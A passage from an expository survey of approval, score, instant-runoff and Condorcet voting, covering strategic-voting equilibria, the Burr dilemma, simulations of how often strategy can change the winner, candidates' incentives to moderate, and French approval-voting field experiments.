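In the first poll, Right leads and Left is second. Left's supporters prefer Center to Right, so they approve Center as well as Left, and Center moves into first place. In the second poll, Left is the runner-up, so Right's supporters approve Center to keep Left from winning. In the third poll, Right is the runner-up, so Left's supporters approve Center again. After that, no voter has a reason to change their ballot.

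Laslier proves that whenever expectations settle like this, without ties, the winner is the Condorcet winner. Under the leader rule, every voter approves exactly one of the top two candidates, so those two candidates' approval shares add up to 100 percent and the runner-up has less than half. The other candidates have even less. Each of the leader's rivals is approved by exactly the voters who prefer that rival to the leader. So fewer than half the voters prefer any given rival to the leader, and the leader would win every two-way vote.

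Strategic voting therefore changes what kind of centrist score voting elects. In the earlier example, with five voters at 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, honest scores based on squared distance elected the candidate at 6, who was nearest the centroid. If each voter is replaced by a group of equal size, the three groups on the left prefer the candidate at 3, who is nearest the median, to either rival. Under the leader rule, that candidate wins with 60 percent approval to 40 percent for each of the others.

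The theorem requires a Condorcet winner. If the majority's preferences form a cycle, most voters will prefer someone else to whoever is leading, so no leader can last. Voters must also agree on which candidates are in first and second place, and care only about who wins. Laslier doesn't prove that a series of polls will always reach the equilibrium. Brams and Fishburn gave an example in which voters kept reacting to new polls and the same results kept recurring, even though there was a Condorcet winner.

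The leader rule also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose 50 percent of voters approve both A and B, 10 percent approve only A, and 40 percent approve only C. If approvals go unrecorded independently of one another, B is A's most likely rival. But if the uncertainty is about who will turn out, A and B gain or lose most of their votes together. B can then catch A only if almost nobody in the A-only group votes, while C can catch A if turnout among A's supporters is moderately low. The most likely tie is therefore between A and C, who are expected to finish first and third, and voters who follow the leader rule can vote the wrong way.

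Game theorists often model uncertain turnout by drawing the number of voters from a Poisson distribution. In *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson Games*, Durand, Macé and Núñez (2019) prove that in three-candidate elections under this model, no stable equilibrium has the pattern of ties that the leader rule relies on. They also cite an example by Núñez in which approval voting fails to elect a candidate whom a majority ranks first.

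Such failures seem to be rare. In *Voter coordination in elections* (2023), the same three researchers prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, at least one equilibrium under approval voting elects that candidate. In their simulated campaigns, where some voters change their ballots after each poll, the Condorcet winner "virtually always" wins under approval voting but often loses under plurality voting. Approval voting still does better than plurality when a fixed share of voters ignore strategy. This evidence is reassuring because it doesn't depend on Laslier's assumption of independent errors, but it covers only elections with three candidates and voters who can all see the polls.

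### Expectations that confirm themselves

Polls can also mislead voters. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) defines a voting equilibrium as a situation in which voters act on their beliefs about which races will be close, and the result justifies those beliefs. An election can have several equilibria with different winners.

In the 100-voter example, if everyone believes that only Left and Right can win under plurality voting, Center's supporters switch to whichever of the two they prefer. Left then wins 55 to 45 and Center gets no votes. The belief is self-fulfilling, even though Center would beat either rival one on one. Approval voting undermines this belief, because Left's supporters can approve Center as well as Left.

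Approval voting can have bad equilibria too. Suppose everyone in this electorate rates their second choice halfway between the other two candidates and believes that each pair of candidates is equally likely to be in a close race for first. Nobody then expects to gain or lose by approving a second choice. If 8 wing voters also approve Center, 7 of Center's supporters also approve Left, and 5 also approve Right, all three candidates get 40 approvals. The three-way tie justifies the voters' belief that any pair could be in a close race, and Center may lose.

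That tie is easily broken. If a poll puts the three candidates in any clear order and voters follow the leader rule, Center leads the next poll. When voters differ in how they feel about their second choices, a tie requires a particular balance of beliefs and preferences, which may not exist.

Courtin and Nuñez (2021), in *Who Wins and Loses Under Approval Voting?*, identify elections where this problem can't arise. They call a candidate viable if more voters rank that candidate above last place than rank any one rival first. If at most two candidates are viable, the Condorcet winner is the only possible equilibrium winner. In the 100-voter example, all three candidates are viable, because no candidate has more than 35 first choices and even Right, whom 55 voters rank last, is ranked higher by the other 45.

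### Two allies and a common opponent

Approval voting has more trouble when two candidates compete for the same supporters. In a 2007 article, the political scientist Jack Nagel named this the Burr dilemma, after Aaron Burr. In the presidential election of 1800, each elector cast two equal votes, and Burr tied with his running mate, Thomas Jefferson. The problem is also called the chicken dilemma, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

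Weber studies voting equilibria using an electorate in which candidates 1 and 2 are allies and candidate 3 is their common opponent.

| Share of voters | Utility of candidate 1 | Utility of candidate 2 | Utility of candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 30% | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If both allied groups approve candidates 1 and 2, those candidates tie with 60 percent and candidate 3 gets 40. If only the first group doesn't approve candidate 2, candidate 1 wins with 60 percent, candidate 3 gets 40, and candidate 2 gets 30. If both groups approve only their own favorite, candidates 1 and 2 get 30 percent each and candidate 3 wins with 40, although 60 percent of voters like that candidate least.

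Each group does best if it withholds and the other shares. Each values an outright win at 10, a tie broken by drawing lots at 9.5, a win by the other ally at 9, and a win by the opponent at 0. A group should therefore withhold only if it thinks the chance that the other group will also withhold is less than 1 in 19. If each group valued a win by the other ally at only 5, that threshold would rise to 1 in 3. Groups should therefore be more willing to risk withholding when they like each other's candidate less.

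Individual voters are harder to coordinate than these groups. When polls show both allies at 60 percent, the most likely tie is between them, so each of their supporters has a reason to approve only one. If they all do so, the next poll shows candidate 3 ahead, and they all have a reason to approve both again. Whether candidate 3 wins may depend on which poll comes last. Weber finds three equilibria. Candidate 1 wins in one, and candidate 2 wins in another. In the last, one-third of the allied voters approve both allies, and all three candidates tie at 40 percent.

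Laslier's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that voters are never indifferent between two candidates. Here, the opponent's supporters don't care which ally wins. If they slightly preferred candidate 1, then under the leader rule they would approve candidate 1 whenever the allies were the top two. Candidate 1 would then pull ahead of candidate 2, and the allied voters could safely unite behind candidate 1. The dilemma is therefore most dangerous when the opponent's supporters see no difference between the allies or refuse to help either.

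Warren Smith and Tom Smith (no relation) accept in a reply to Nagel that the dilemma is real and can split votes under approval voting. They note that Burr and Jefferson still finished ahead of everyone else in 1800, so the worst outcome didn't happen. They think it plausibly would have happened in Portugal's 1986 presidential election under approval voting.

They also argue that score voting would help, because a voter could give one ally 99 points and the other 97. In Weber's electorate, the allies beat candidate 3 as long as each group gives the other's candidate more than a third of the maximum score on average. Score voting makes it easier to cooperate, but voters still have the same incentive not to, since giving an ally 97 points means forgoing the strategy of using only the top and bottom scores.

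IRV avoids the problem in this electorate. When one ally is eliminated, that candidate's votes pass to the other, who wins 60 to 40. Nagel therefore urged researchers to give IRV more attention. But the same voters can face another dilemma under IRV. In *Phenomenon like "Burr Dilemma" for IRV (instant runoff voting)*, 20 people rank Hamilton first, 10 rank Jefferson first and 29 rank Burr first. Jefferson is eliminated, and Hamilton beats Burr 30 to 29. Burr's supporters all prefer Jefferson to Hamilton, so they would have done better if 10 of them had ranked Jefferson first, because Jefferson would then have won.

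### Later-no-harm

A voting method satisfies later-no-harm if supporting an additional, less-liked candidate can never cause someone the voter likes better to lose. IRV satisfies it because officials look at a lower choice on a ballot only after every candidate ranked above it has been eliminated, when it can no longer hurt them.

Approval voting fails this test. In Weber's electorate, if both allied groups approve both allies, the two candidates tie and candidate 2 may win the draw. The first group could have made sure candidate 1 won by not approving candidate 2. Score voting fails for the same reason, since every point for a second choice counts against the first.

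FairVote, a US group that promotes IRV, considers strategic voting a fatal flaw in approval voting. Its *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* argues that voters who approve only their favorite will gain an advantage over those who follow the instructions and approve several candidates. A similar problem can arise in score voting. Suppose 55 people give X 10 points and Y 4, while 45 people give Y 10 points and X 4. X wins by 730 to 670. If the smaller group cuts X's score to 0, Y wins by 670 to 550. The larger group can win again by cutting Y's score to 0, but only if its members know they need to.

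IRV satisfies later-no-harm by ignoring voters' second choices until their first choices are eliminated, but this also leads it to eliminate centrists. According to Green-Armytage, Douglas Woodall showed that no method that always elects the Condorcet winner can satisfy later-no-harm. A method that satisfies later-no-harm therefore can't guarantee that the middle candidate wins whenever a majority prefers that candidate to each rival.

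The tie-breaking rule often favors approving a second choice, even though doing so might make the voter's first choice lose. But voters may worry about this risk more than the mathematics warrants and approve only one candidate. If this bullet voting were widespread, approval voting would work like plurality voting.

### How often could strategy change the winner?

FairVote also cites Green-Armytage's simulations, in which IRV was far less vulnerable to strategy than approval or score voting. An election counts as vulnerable if some group of voters could change their ballots, while everyone else votes honestly, and elect a candidate they all prefer to the honest winner. Honest approval voters use the above-average rule, and honest score voters normalize their scores.

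Green-Armytage used computer-generated electorates and 21,474 responses to American National Election Studies surveys from 1968 to 2008, in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100. The table shows the percentage of elections that were vulnerable. The Condorcet method is minimax. If no candidate beats all the others, minimax elects the one whose worst defeat is the mildest.

| | IRV | Condorcet | Plurality | Approval | Score |
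|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey ratings, 3 candidates | 3 | 28 | 29 | 58 | 59 |
| Survey ratings, 6 candidates | 22 | 57 | 70 | 88 | 93 |
| Four issues, 3 candidates | 3 | 20 | 21 | 47 | 47 |
| One issue, 3 candidates | 17 | 15 | 28 | 55 | 59 |
| One issue, 5 candidates | 59 | 58 | 73 | 91 | 96 |

IRV resists strategic voting partly because it is immune to burying, which means lowering the honest winner's score or rank to help someone else. Moving a candidate further down an IRV ballot makes no difference until everyone above that candidate has been eliminated. Green-Armytage also proves that if the Condorcet winner is the first choice of more than a third of voters, IRV elects that candidate and no group can gain by changing its votes. This holds because the winner's supporters have no reason to switch, and a candidate with more than a third of the vote can't come last among three or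 more.

A squeezed centrist usually has less than a third of first choices, so this protection is missing when it would help centrists most. IRV's advantage over the Condorcet method also disappears when there is only one issue, which is when rivals can most easily surround a middle candidate. If IRV doesn't elect the Condorcet winner when everyone votes honestly, a majority prefers that candidate to the IRV winner and can elect them by ranking them first. Every center squeeze therefore counts as an election vulnerable to strategic voting.

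Burying is a large part of why approval and score voting are vulnerable to strategy. In the three-candidate survey elections, it could change the winner 50 percent of the time under approval voting and 45 percent under score voting. Voters could change the result in every vulnerable approval election in the survey data with a simple strategy: give the challenger the best possible mark and the candidate who would win under honest voting the worst. That strategy worked in only about 60 percent of the vulnerable IRV elections, and the rest required more complicated ones.

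However, a vulnerable election doesn't necessarily have a bad result. When the five groups of voters used the leader rule, a majority replaced the candidate nearest the centroid with the Condorcet winner. Green-Armytage's test counts that election as vulnerable, but people who believe in majority rule will welcome the change, though those who think the candidate with the highest total utility should win may regret it.

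The test also leaves out other voters' responses. In the 100-voter example, suppose Center's supporters all approve their second choices, and 18 of Right's supporters and 16 of Left's also approve Center. Center wins with 66 approvals to Left's 55 and Right's 45. If those 16 Left supporters withdraw their approval of Center, Left wins by 55 to 50, but only if the other voters don't anticipate the change. The 17 remaining supporters of Right prefer Center to Left, and if they approve Center too, Center wins with 67. Center's own supporters could also stop approving Left.

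Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) acknowledge these limits in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*. They say a fuller measure might account for how much utility a strategy could destroy, how many people it needs, or how easily others can block it. They also note that successful strategy can raise or lower total utility. But they give good reasons to want a method that resists strategy. Strategic ballots make it harder to predict how well a method will work and reveal less about what voters really think, which may make the winner seem less legitimate.

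The optimistic results for approval voting depend on informed voters reacting to polls. If polls are poor, or if only one side votes strategically, simulations of well-coordinated electorates are a weaker guide to the outcome.

Green-Armytage and colleagues tested 54 methods and found that IRV and Condorcet-Hare resisted strategy best, apart from methods that let a single ballot decide. Condorcet-Hare elects the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat each rival one on one, and uses IRV if there isn't one. With honest ballots, it always elects a middle candidate who is the Condorcet winner, so a method can avoid the center squeeze and still be less open to strategy than approval and score voting.

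## Do these methods encourage candidates to seek broad support?

A voting method can produce centrist winners by picking the most central candidate from whoever is running, or by giving candidates a reason to move toward the center. The simulations so far test only the first, because their candidates never move. The second may matter more. Ogren (2022), an essay by a voting-methods researcher, gives an admittedly crude estimate that almost all the benefit of better voting methods would come from reducing polarization rather than from electing better leaders.

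Plurality voting is bad at picking a centrist from a crowded field, but when only two candidates run, it gives both a reason to move toward the median voter. *Robust Electoral Competition*, by Atkinson and Ganz, explains this with seven voters on a line, at positions 1 to 7. If Left stands at 3 and Right at 6, Left wins 4 to 3 because the median voter, at 4, is closer to Left. If Right moves to 4.5, Right wins 4 to 3. Each loser has a reason to move further in, until both candidates stand at 4.

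This pull weakens if one side stops competing. If Right's party insists on a candidate at 7, Left can win from 2, and will be tempted to do so if its politicians want left-wing policies. Atkinson and Ganz argue that a good voting method should then allow a third candidate to enter in the middle and win. The threat of such a candidate would keep both parties closer to the center.

### Could everyone stay at the median?

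In *Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives in Electoral Systems* (1990), the political scientist Gary Cox studied elections with more than two candidates. He set out to extend the median voter theorem to a wide class of electoral systems, or to show where it fails. One test is whether all the candidates could take the same position without any of them gaining by moving away from it.

Plurality voting fails this test with three candidates. If all three stand at the median, each gets a third of the vote. A candidate who moves slightly to the right then wins, because they become the nearest candidate for almost half the voters, while the other two split the rest and get about a quarter each.

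Under approval voting with the above-average rule, a candidate who takes the same step away from the median loses. The candidates now hold only two positions, and voters approve everyone at the nearer one. The candidate who moved gets slightly less than half the voters, while the two at the median each get slightly more than half, because their supporters can approve both. By the same reasoning, if all three had started together away from the median, a candidate who stepped toward it would have won. The median is therefore the only position that all the candidates can share without one of them gaining by moving, however many there are.

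Plurality and approval voting also differ when candidates start far apart. Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with two candidates at ¼ and two at ¾. Under plurality voting, each gets 25 percent. If one of the candidates at ¼ moves to ½, that candidate still gets 25 percent and loses to the candidate still at ¼, who now gets 37.5 percent. Under approval voting with the above-average rule and squared distances, the candidate who moves to ½ gets 87.5 percent approval, and no rival gets more than 47.5 percent.

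Score voting has the same effect as approval voting when candidates stand at only two positions and voters stretch their scores to use the full range, because every voter gives the nearer position the top score and the other the bottom score. If voters instead score candidates by squared distance on a common scale, the safest position is the average of the voters' positions.

But approval voting can also draw candidates away from the center. If voters approve everyone within a fixed distance, a candidate does best at the position with the most voters within that distance. In the earlier electorate with spread-out camps around −1 and +1, a candidate in either camp beat one in the middle when that distance was 0.75, so candidates who want to win would join a camp.

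Bullet voting also weakens candidates' incentive to move toward the center. *Multiple Votes, Multiple Candidacies and Polarization* (Dellis and Oak 2013) summarizes Cox as finding that candidates have more reason to converge when voters cast more votes, and less reason when voters may leave some unused. Approval voting allows both. Suppose three candidates stand at the center of an electorate whose views follow a bell curve, and a random 20 percent of voters approve only one candidate, choosing by chance between candidates they like equally. One candidate can then win by moving away from the center, but only if the move is less than about 0.13 standard deviations. If everyone bullet votes, as under plurality voting, the limit is about 0.86. In this model, a moderate amount of bullet voting therefore weakens the incentive only slightly.

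Candidates also have a reason to moderate if being a voter's last choice hurts them. *Electoral Competition under Best-Worst Voting Rules* (2016) studies methods in which each voter votes for a favorite and against a least favorite. It finds that when the favorable vote counts for more, candidates still spread out, but less than under plurality voting.

### When people choose whether to run

Cox's model fixes the set of candidates, while Dellis and Oak let people decide whether to run, at some cost to themselves. Their candidates can credibly promise only the policy they personally want, so moderation has to come from a change in who runs.

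In their main example, a community elects someone to set a tax rate. A third of voters want a rate below 40 percent, a third want 40 to 60, and a third want more than 60. Two potential candidates are on the left, two are at the median of 50 percent, and two are on the right, with left and right equally far from the median.

Under plurality voting, one candidate runs on each side, because a second would split that side's vote. These two candidates tie, and they can stay far apart as long as a centrist couldn't enter and win. If they want rates of 30 and 70 percent, a centrist who entered would tie with them at a third of the vote each. If they were any further apart, the centrist would win, so these are the most extreme rates that plurality voting can support.

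If everyone must vote for two candidates, two people will run on each side, because they no longer split the vote. Voters on each wing will give both votes to their own side. If the left-wing candidates want a rate of 22 percent and the right-wing candidates want 78, a centrist would be the first choice of 40 percent of voters, who would have to give their second votes to the wings. Each wing candidate would get 30 percent from their own side and 10 percent from the centrist's supporters, so all five would tie at 40. Rates as extreme as 22 and 78 percent are therefore possible, because the wings run more candidates and take the extra votes that were supposed to help a centrist.

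Approval voting doesn't force anyone to use a second vote, so the outcome depends on whom voters approve. Dellis and Oak consider the honest ballots that are worst for the centrist, in which wing voters approve only their own side while the centrist's supporters also approve the wing they prefer. The centrist then needs more than half of first choices, and their formula allows tax rates almost as low as 10 percent or as high as 90. Under the above-average rule, by contrast, everyone in the example with squared-distance utilities would approve a centrist who entered between two equal wings. A contest between left and right could then survive only if both wanted rates between about 36 and 64 percent, a narrower range than under plurality voting and close enough to the median that the centrist wouldn't bother to run.

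Approval voting does better when voters are strategic, at least on a single left-right line. Dellis and Oak (2005) find in *Approval voting with endogenous candidates* that the outcome is then always close to the median voter's position, provided that voters are fairly sincere and nobody runs just as a spoiler. When there are several issues, approval voting can fail in the same ways as plurality voting, including by not electing the Condorcet winner.

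*Would letting people vote for multiple candidates yield policy moderation?* (Dellis 2009) extends the analysis to other methods, including the Borda count. Letting people support several candidates moderates policy under certain conditions, but if even one of those conditions fails, it can make policy more extreme. The Borda count moderates policy the most when every candidate has a serious chance of winning, but approval voting can do better when some candidates are spoilers.

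In the 2013 model, IRV avoids the problem of duplicate candidates. If a wing runs two candidates, the votes for whichever is eliminated first can transfer to the other, so the second candidate adds nothing. Dellis and Oak conclude that IRV moderates policy compared with plurality voting, while approval voting may not.

### Whose opinion is worth changing?

Besides choosing a position on the political spectrum, politicians decide whom to visit, whom to insult, and whose problems to work on. Ogren (2023), in *Candidate Incentive Distributions*, measures how much a candidate gains by improving their standing with different voters, from their strongest supporters to their strongest opponents.

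Suppose candidate B could persuade either of two voters to prefer B to A. One currently ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, A, B. Under plurality voting, only the first voter is worth persuading, because the second will vote for C anyway. Under IRV, the second voter can help B, but only after C is eliminated. Under a Condorcet method, persuading either voter helps B equally, since each changes one vote in the contest between B and A. Score voting also treats them equally if they use a common scale, because an extra point for B counts the same on any ballot.

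To measure this across many elections, Ogren generates 72 voters using the clustered model from the study by Wolk, Quinn and Ogren. For each candidate, the program sorts the voters from most hostile to most favorable and divides them into 24 groups of three. It recounts the election after making one group like the candidate slightly more, and again after making that group like the candidate slightly less. Ogren records how often these changes turn a loss into a win or a win into a loss, subtracting the rare cases where greater popularity hurts the candidate.

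Finally, Ogren divides each group's figure by the average for all groups. If there were only four groups, and changing their opinions altered 10, 20, 40 and 30 results, the average would be 25 and the groups would score 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 1.2. A score of 2 means that a voter in that group is worth twice as much to the candidate as an average voter.

In elections with five candidates and honest voters, the most hostile voters score almost 0 under plurality voting, 0.31 under IRV, and 0.64 under minimax, a Condorcet method. Candidates under IRV therefore have some reason to court hostile voters, but much more reason to please friendly ones. On average, voters in the friendlier half of the electorate matter nearly three times as much to these candidates as voters in the other half.

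Under approval voting, by contrast, the most valuable voters are those with a middling opinion of the candidate, because a small improvement in that opinion can push the candidate over their approval threshold. Strong opponents are unlikely to approve the candidate, and strong supporters already approve. Supporters still matter a little, because someone who grows fonder of a favorite may stop approving the rivals.

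Ogren also calculates how unevenly each method distributes these incentives. The measure is 0 if every group matters equally, 0.25 if only the friendlier half of voters matters and everyone in it matters equally, and close to 0.5 if only the keenest supporters matter.

| | Three candidates | Ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.178 | 0.287 |
| IRV | 0.114 | 0.172 |
| STAR | 0.080 | 0.028 |

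With ten candidates, plurality voting gives candidates more lopsided incentives to seek support than a method that ignored the less friendly half of the electorate would. Incentives under IRV also become more lopsided as the number of candidates grows, while those under STAR, which adds a runoff to score voting, become more even. Approval voting's incentives become less even with more candidates but remain more even than IRV's.

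Ordinary score voting appears only in a test where some voters bullet vote regardless of what they think of the other candidates. Its incentives for candidates remain more even than IRV's no matter how common this bullet voting is, though the gap shrinks as it becomes more common.

The differences also shrink when voters are strategic. Plurality and IRV voters then pay more attention to which candidates can win, so a candidate has more to gain from people who prefer someone else. For IRV, nearly all of this improvement comes once 60 percent of voters are strategic. Ogren also rescales each voter's opinions to the same spread before ranking voters from hostile to friendly. Without that step, the methods look much more alike, although the results for the most hostile voters barely change.

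Ogren isn't neutral, having recommended in the 2022 essay that donors avoid funding campaigns for IRV. But the 2023 results don't all favor the alternatives. Approval voting gives candidates a strong reason to appeal to voters with middling opinions of them, but only a weak reason to appeal to committed opponents. Ogren doubts that appealing to the middling group would moderate American politics much, because many of these voters aren't political moderates. Some hold more extreme views than loyal partisans do.

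### Does IRV pull candidates inward?

Under IRV, a centrist may have to move away from the center to avoid elimination. In the earlier example with voters spread evenly from 0 to 10, a candidate at 5 gets 30 percent of first choices and is eliminated before rivals at 2 and 8. If the candidate moves to just past 6, they still get 30 percent but take enough voters from the rival at 8 to eliminate that rival instead, and then beat the candidate at 2.

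The centrist has to move farther when voters are more polarized. Suppose 36 percent of voters are below 3, 36 percent are above 7, and 28 percent are in between, with each group spread evenly. The centrist now has to move to almost 7.8, right beside the rival at 8. Atkinson and Ganz (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, use a more general model and also find that a strategic moderate has to take more extreme positions as the electorate polarizes. Ogren cites a study by Robinette that also finds that strategic candidates avoid the exact center under IRV but converge on it under Condorcet methods.

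This doesn't make IRV worse than plurality voting. Atkinson and Ganz point out that when one of three candidates stands at the median, the IRV winner is always at least as close to the median as the plurality winner. The exclusion-zone theorem also limits how extreme IRV winners can be in some electorates. But these results assume the candidates' positions are fixed. *Politics Transformed?* models candidates who choose between mobilizing their core supporters and attracting undecided voters. It finds that ranked-choice voting can push platforms further apart when voters are disengaged, party loyalties are strong, and one candidate has more core supporters than the other.

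The best-known comparison of IRV with Condorcet methods is also about selection. In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) simulated elections in state electorates built from Cooperative Election Study survey data. They drew four voters at random to be the candidates, had everyone rank all four by distance, and repeated this 100,000 times per state. IRV winners were further from the state's median voter than Condorcet winners, especially in polarized states. They concluded that reformers worried about polarization should look beyond IRV.

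McCune and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with more realistic ballots. In American ranked-choice elections with three or four candidates and no strong majority favorite, about a third of voters typically rank only one candidate. To reproduce this, one version of the model had voters rank only candidates fairly close to them. Another added voters who stay home when no candidate is close enough, and voters who misjudge where candidates stand. The table shows the winner's average distance from the median voter, on a line one unit long, in four-candidate races where voters form two camps.

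| | Condorcet | IRV | How much further out IRV's winners are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks all four candidates | 0.101 | 0.142 | 40.6% |
| Voters rank only nearby candidates | 0.144 | 0.148 | 2.8% |
| The same, with abstention and uncertainty | 0.173 | 0.183 | 5.8% |

When voters rank fewer candidates, the gap closes because Condorcet winners end up more than 40 percent further from the median, while IRV winners hardly move. A left-wing voter who ranks only left-wing candidates does not help a centrist against a candidate on the right, so the centrist may lose that contest.

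This finding depends on why voters leave candidates off their ballots. When McCune and colleagues shortened ballots at random instead, Condorcet methods kept more of their advantage in Michigan, their example of a closely divided state. They also acknowledge that distance may be a poor guide to which candidates voters rank. A voter on the far left might rank a moderate conservative to put a stronger conservative last. Methods with similar average distances can also elect different candidates, as IRV and Condorcet voting did about 35 percent of the time in one set of Michigan simulations.

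McCune and colleagues didn't test approval or score voting, so their study can't be used to compare either with IRV. They did identify a danger that all these methods share, since a centrist can't benefit from support that voters leave off the ballot. A left-wing voter who approves only left-wing candidates treats the centrist and the right-wing candidate the same, as does one who ranks only left-wing candidates. Under score voting, that voter can give the centrist 2 points out of 10 instead of none, but doesn't have to.

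The study's results for two other methods offer some indirect evidence that score and approval voting may favor candidates near the median. In the most complicated version of the two-camp model with four candidates, Bucklin voting produced the winner closest to the median in 29 states, the Borda count in 21 and IRV in one, counting the District of Columbia as a state. Bucklin counts first choices, then adds second choices if nobody has a majority, and so on, which resembles approval voting with a falling threshold. Borda adds up points, as score voting does. But both methods use only rankings, so voters can't set their own thresholds or scores.

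Instead of changing their positions, candidates can also ask their supporters to vote for nobody else. McCune and colleagues consider how Sarah Palin and Mary Peltola might have campaigned in Alaska in August 2022 under a Condorcet method if polls had shown Nick Begich winning. They could have moved toward Begich or asked their supporters to rank nobody else. If about 8,500 more Palin supporters had ranked only her, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner. Candidates would have a similar reason to ask for single votes under approval voting, and Ogren notes that many IRV supporters expect them to. It is less clear how well this would work. In the actual election, Palin asked her supporters to rank only her, and 36 percent of them did.

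## What do experiments and real elections show?

In simulations, the programmer decides how voters choose which candidates to approve. To learn how real people vote, researchers have set up experimental ballot boxes beside official ones in France and surveyed Americans about presidential candidates. Two American cities, Fargo and St. Louis, have also used approval voting in public elections. No public election in modern times appears to have used score voting, so the evidence on that method comes from experiments and surveys.

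### A village and a suburb in 2002

The first round of a French presidential election sends the top two candidates to a runoff. In 2002, sixteen candidates ran. President Jacques Chirac came first, and Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far-right National Front unexpectedly finished second, ahead of the Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin.

On the same day, voters in the village of Gy-les-Nonains and in part of Orsay, near Paris, could also fill in an approval ballot. A week earlier, the researchers had written to every registered voter to explain approval voting. After casting their official vote, people could go to a second set of booths in the same room or the next one. About 78 percent of them did, which gave 2,597 participants (Laslier 2009, *Lessons From In Situ Experiments during French Elections*).

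Participants in the 2002 French experiment approved 3.15 of the 16 candidates on average. Bullet voting was rare, with only 11 percent approving just one candidate, but these ballots couldn't elect anyone. A Jospin supporter could also approve a rival without hurting Jospin's chances, and might have approved fewer candidates if the presidency had depended on it.

In Gy-les-Nonains, approval voting helped François Bayrou, a candidate of the center-right, much more than it helped Le Pen.

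| | Official vote | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Chirac | 19.6% | 38.2% |
| Le Pen | 19.6% | 32.7% |
| Jospin | 11.1% | 23.9% |
| Bayrou | 6.7% | 23.4% |

Bayrou's support more than tripled, while Le Pen's rose by about two-thirds. Le Pen still came second in the village, but one village can't represent the whole of France. According to Barbaro's *Election methods and political polarization* (2025), a fuller analysis of the experiment by Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten found that Le Pen would have done significantly worse under approval voting.

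Of the 85 villagers who approved Bayrou, 47 also approved Chirac, 22 Le Pen and only 14 Jospin. Bayrou was acceptable to many people on the right but few on the left, unlike the middle candidates in most models, who draw second choices from both wings. Fifty-one villagers approved both Chirac and Le Pen, so a candidate whom many voters detest can still get approvals from outside the far right.

All the candidates had campaigned for an election in which each voter had one vote. Under approval voting, Le Pen might have courted Chirac's supporters, or different candidates might have run. An experiment run alongside an official election can't test either possibility.

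### What happens when voters give scores?

Before the 2002 election, the researchers tried a scale from 0 to 10 on students in Paris. About half of the 6,120 scores were 0. Many students gave some candidates a 0 and left others blank, although the ballot told them that a blank counted as 0. Laslier suspects that they meant different things by the two. Averaging only the scores that voters gave would preserve that difference, but it could elect a candidate almost nobody has heard of, because the few people who score an unknown candidate tend to be supporters.

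In *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting*, Baujard and Igersheim (2010) describe testing both methods at six polling stations in 2007. They considered a scale of −1, 0 and 1, which is easy to understand, but many voters left the little-known candidate Gérard Schivardi blank. If a blank counts as 0 on that scale, an unknown candidate gets a higher score from voters with no opinion than a famous candidate gets from voters who dislike him or her. Baujard and Igersheim therefore used 0, 1 and 2, so that a blank earned the lowest score. The choice of scale matters for any claim about broad appeal because a badly designed scale can reward candidates for being unknown.

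The 2012 experiment gives the most direct support for that claim. Researchers invited about 5,000 voters in Louvigny, Saint-Étienne and Strasbourg to try approval voting and three versions of score voting, and 2,340 took part. In *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2013) divide the candidates into "exclusive" ones, who arouse strong feelings, and "inclusive" ones, who attract support from a wide range of voters. They find that the official two-round system favors exclusive candidates, while approval and score voting favor inclusive ones. They attribute this to voters being able to support several candidates under approval and score voting, and to the official system encouraging a particular kind of strategic voting.

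*Vote par approbation, vote par note*, an article on the same experiment, reports that approval voting ranked the candidates quite differently from the official vote, and that score voting tended to widen the difference on every scoring scale.

Those results include a correction for who took part, which these experiments badly need. In a 2017 sample from Strasbourg, 35 percent of participants said they had voted for the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who got about 20 percent nationally. In *Approval with Runoff*, Delemazure, Lang and colleagues (2022) use participants' reported official votes to weight the results. To match the national result, each Mélenchon voter would count as about 0.57 of a person, and supporters of underrepresented candidates would count as more than one. Weighting can't correct for differences between participants and non-participants who voted for the same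 candidate. If Le Pen voters who take part are friendlier to other candidates than those who don't, the weighted result will still be wrong.

Voters like longer scales and negative scores because these let them express more. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon tested both in 2017 and found some of the effects regrettable (*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, 2020). Evidence for one version of score voting may therefore not apply to another.

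### Does France fit on a line?

*Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) uses a larger sample, the approval ballots of 20,076 people who took part online in 2017, to find the order of the 11 candidates that best fits the ballots. A ballot fits if the approved candidates are all next to each other in that order. In the best order, more than 60 percent of ballots fit. This is decent support for the spatial model on a single line, though a ballot that approves only one candidate fits automatically, and a large minority of ballots didn't fit.

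In *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election*, Baujard sees signs in that year's approval results that the barriers between political camps, including those between traditional and populist parties, were weakening in voters' minds. If so, a populist may win approvals from mainstream voters, and approval voting may hold such candidates back less than it seemed to in 2002.

The latest published data come from the 2022 election, when the experiment again ran online. It was much smaller, with usable approval ballots from 1,379 people. *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems* (2026) analyzes 2,287 participants' comparisons of the candidates and finds that the Green candidate, Yannick Jadot, would have won under the Borda count. He got less than 5 percent of the official vote. The Borda count rewards second and third choices,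 which could explain some of this gap, but the gap may be due more to who volunteers for online voting experiments.

People also fill in these ballots less consistently than theorists assume. In nine French datasets from 2002 to 2022, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) finds many cases where someone approved one candidate but not another they ranked higher. Some of these voters may have been strategic and others careless.

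### American surveys

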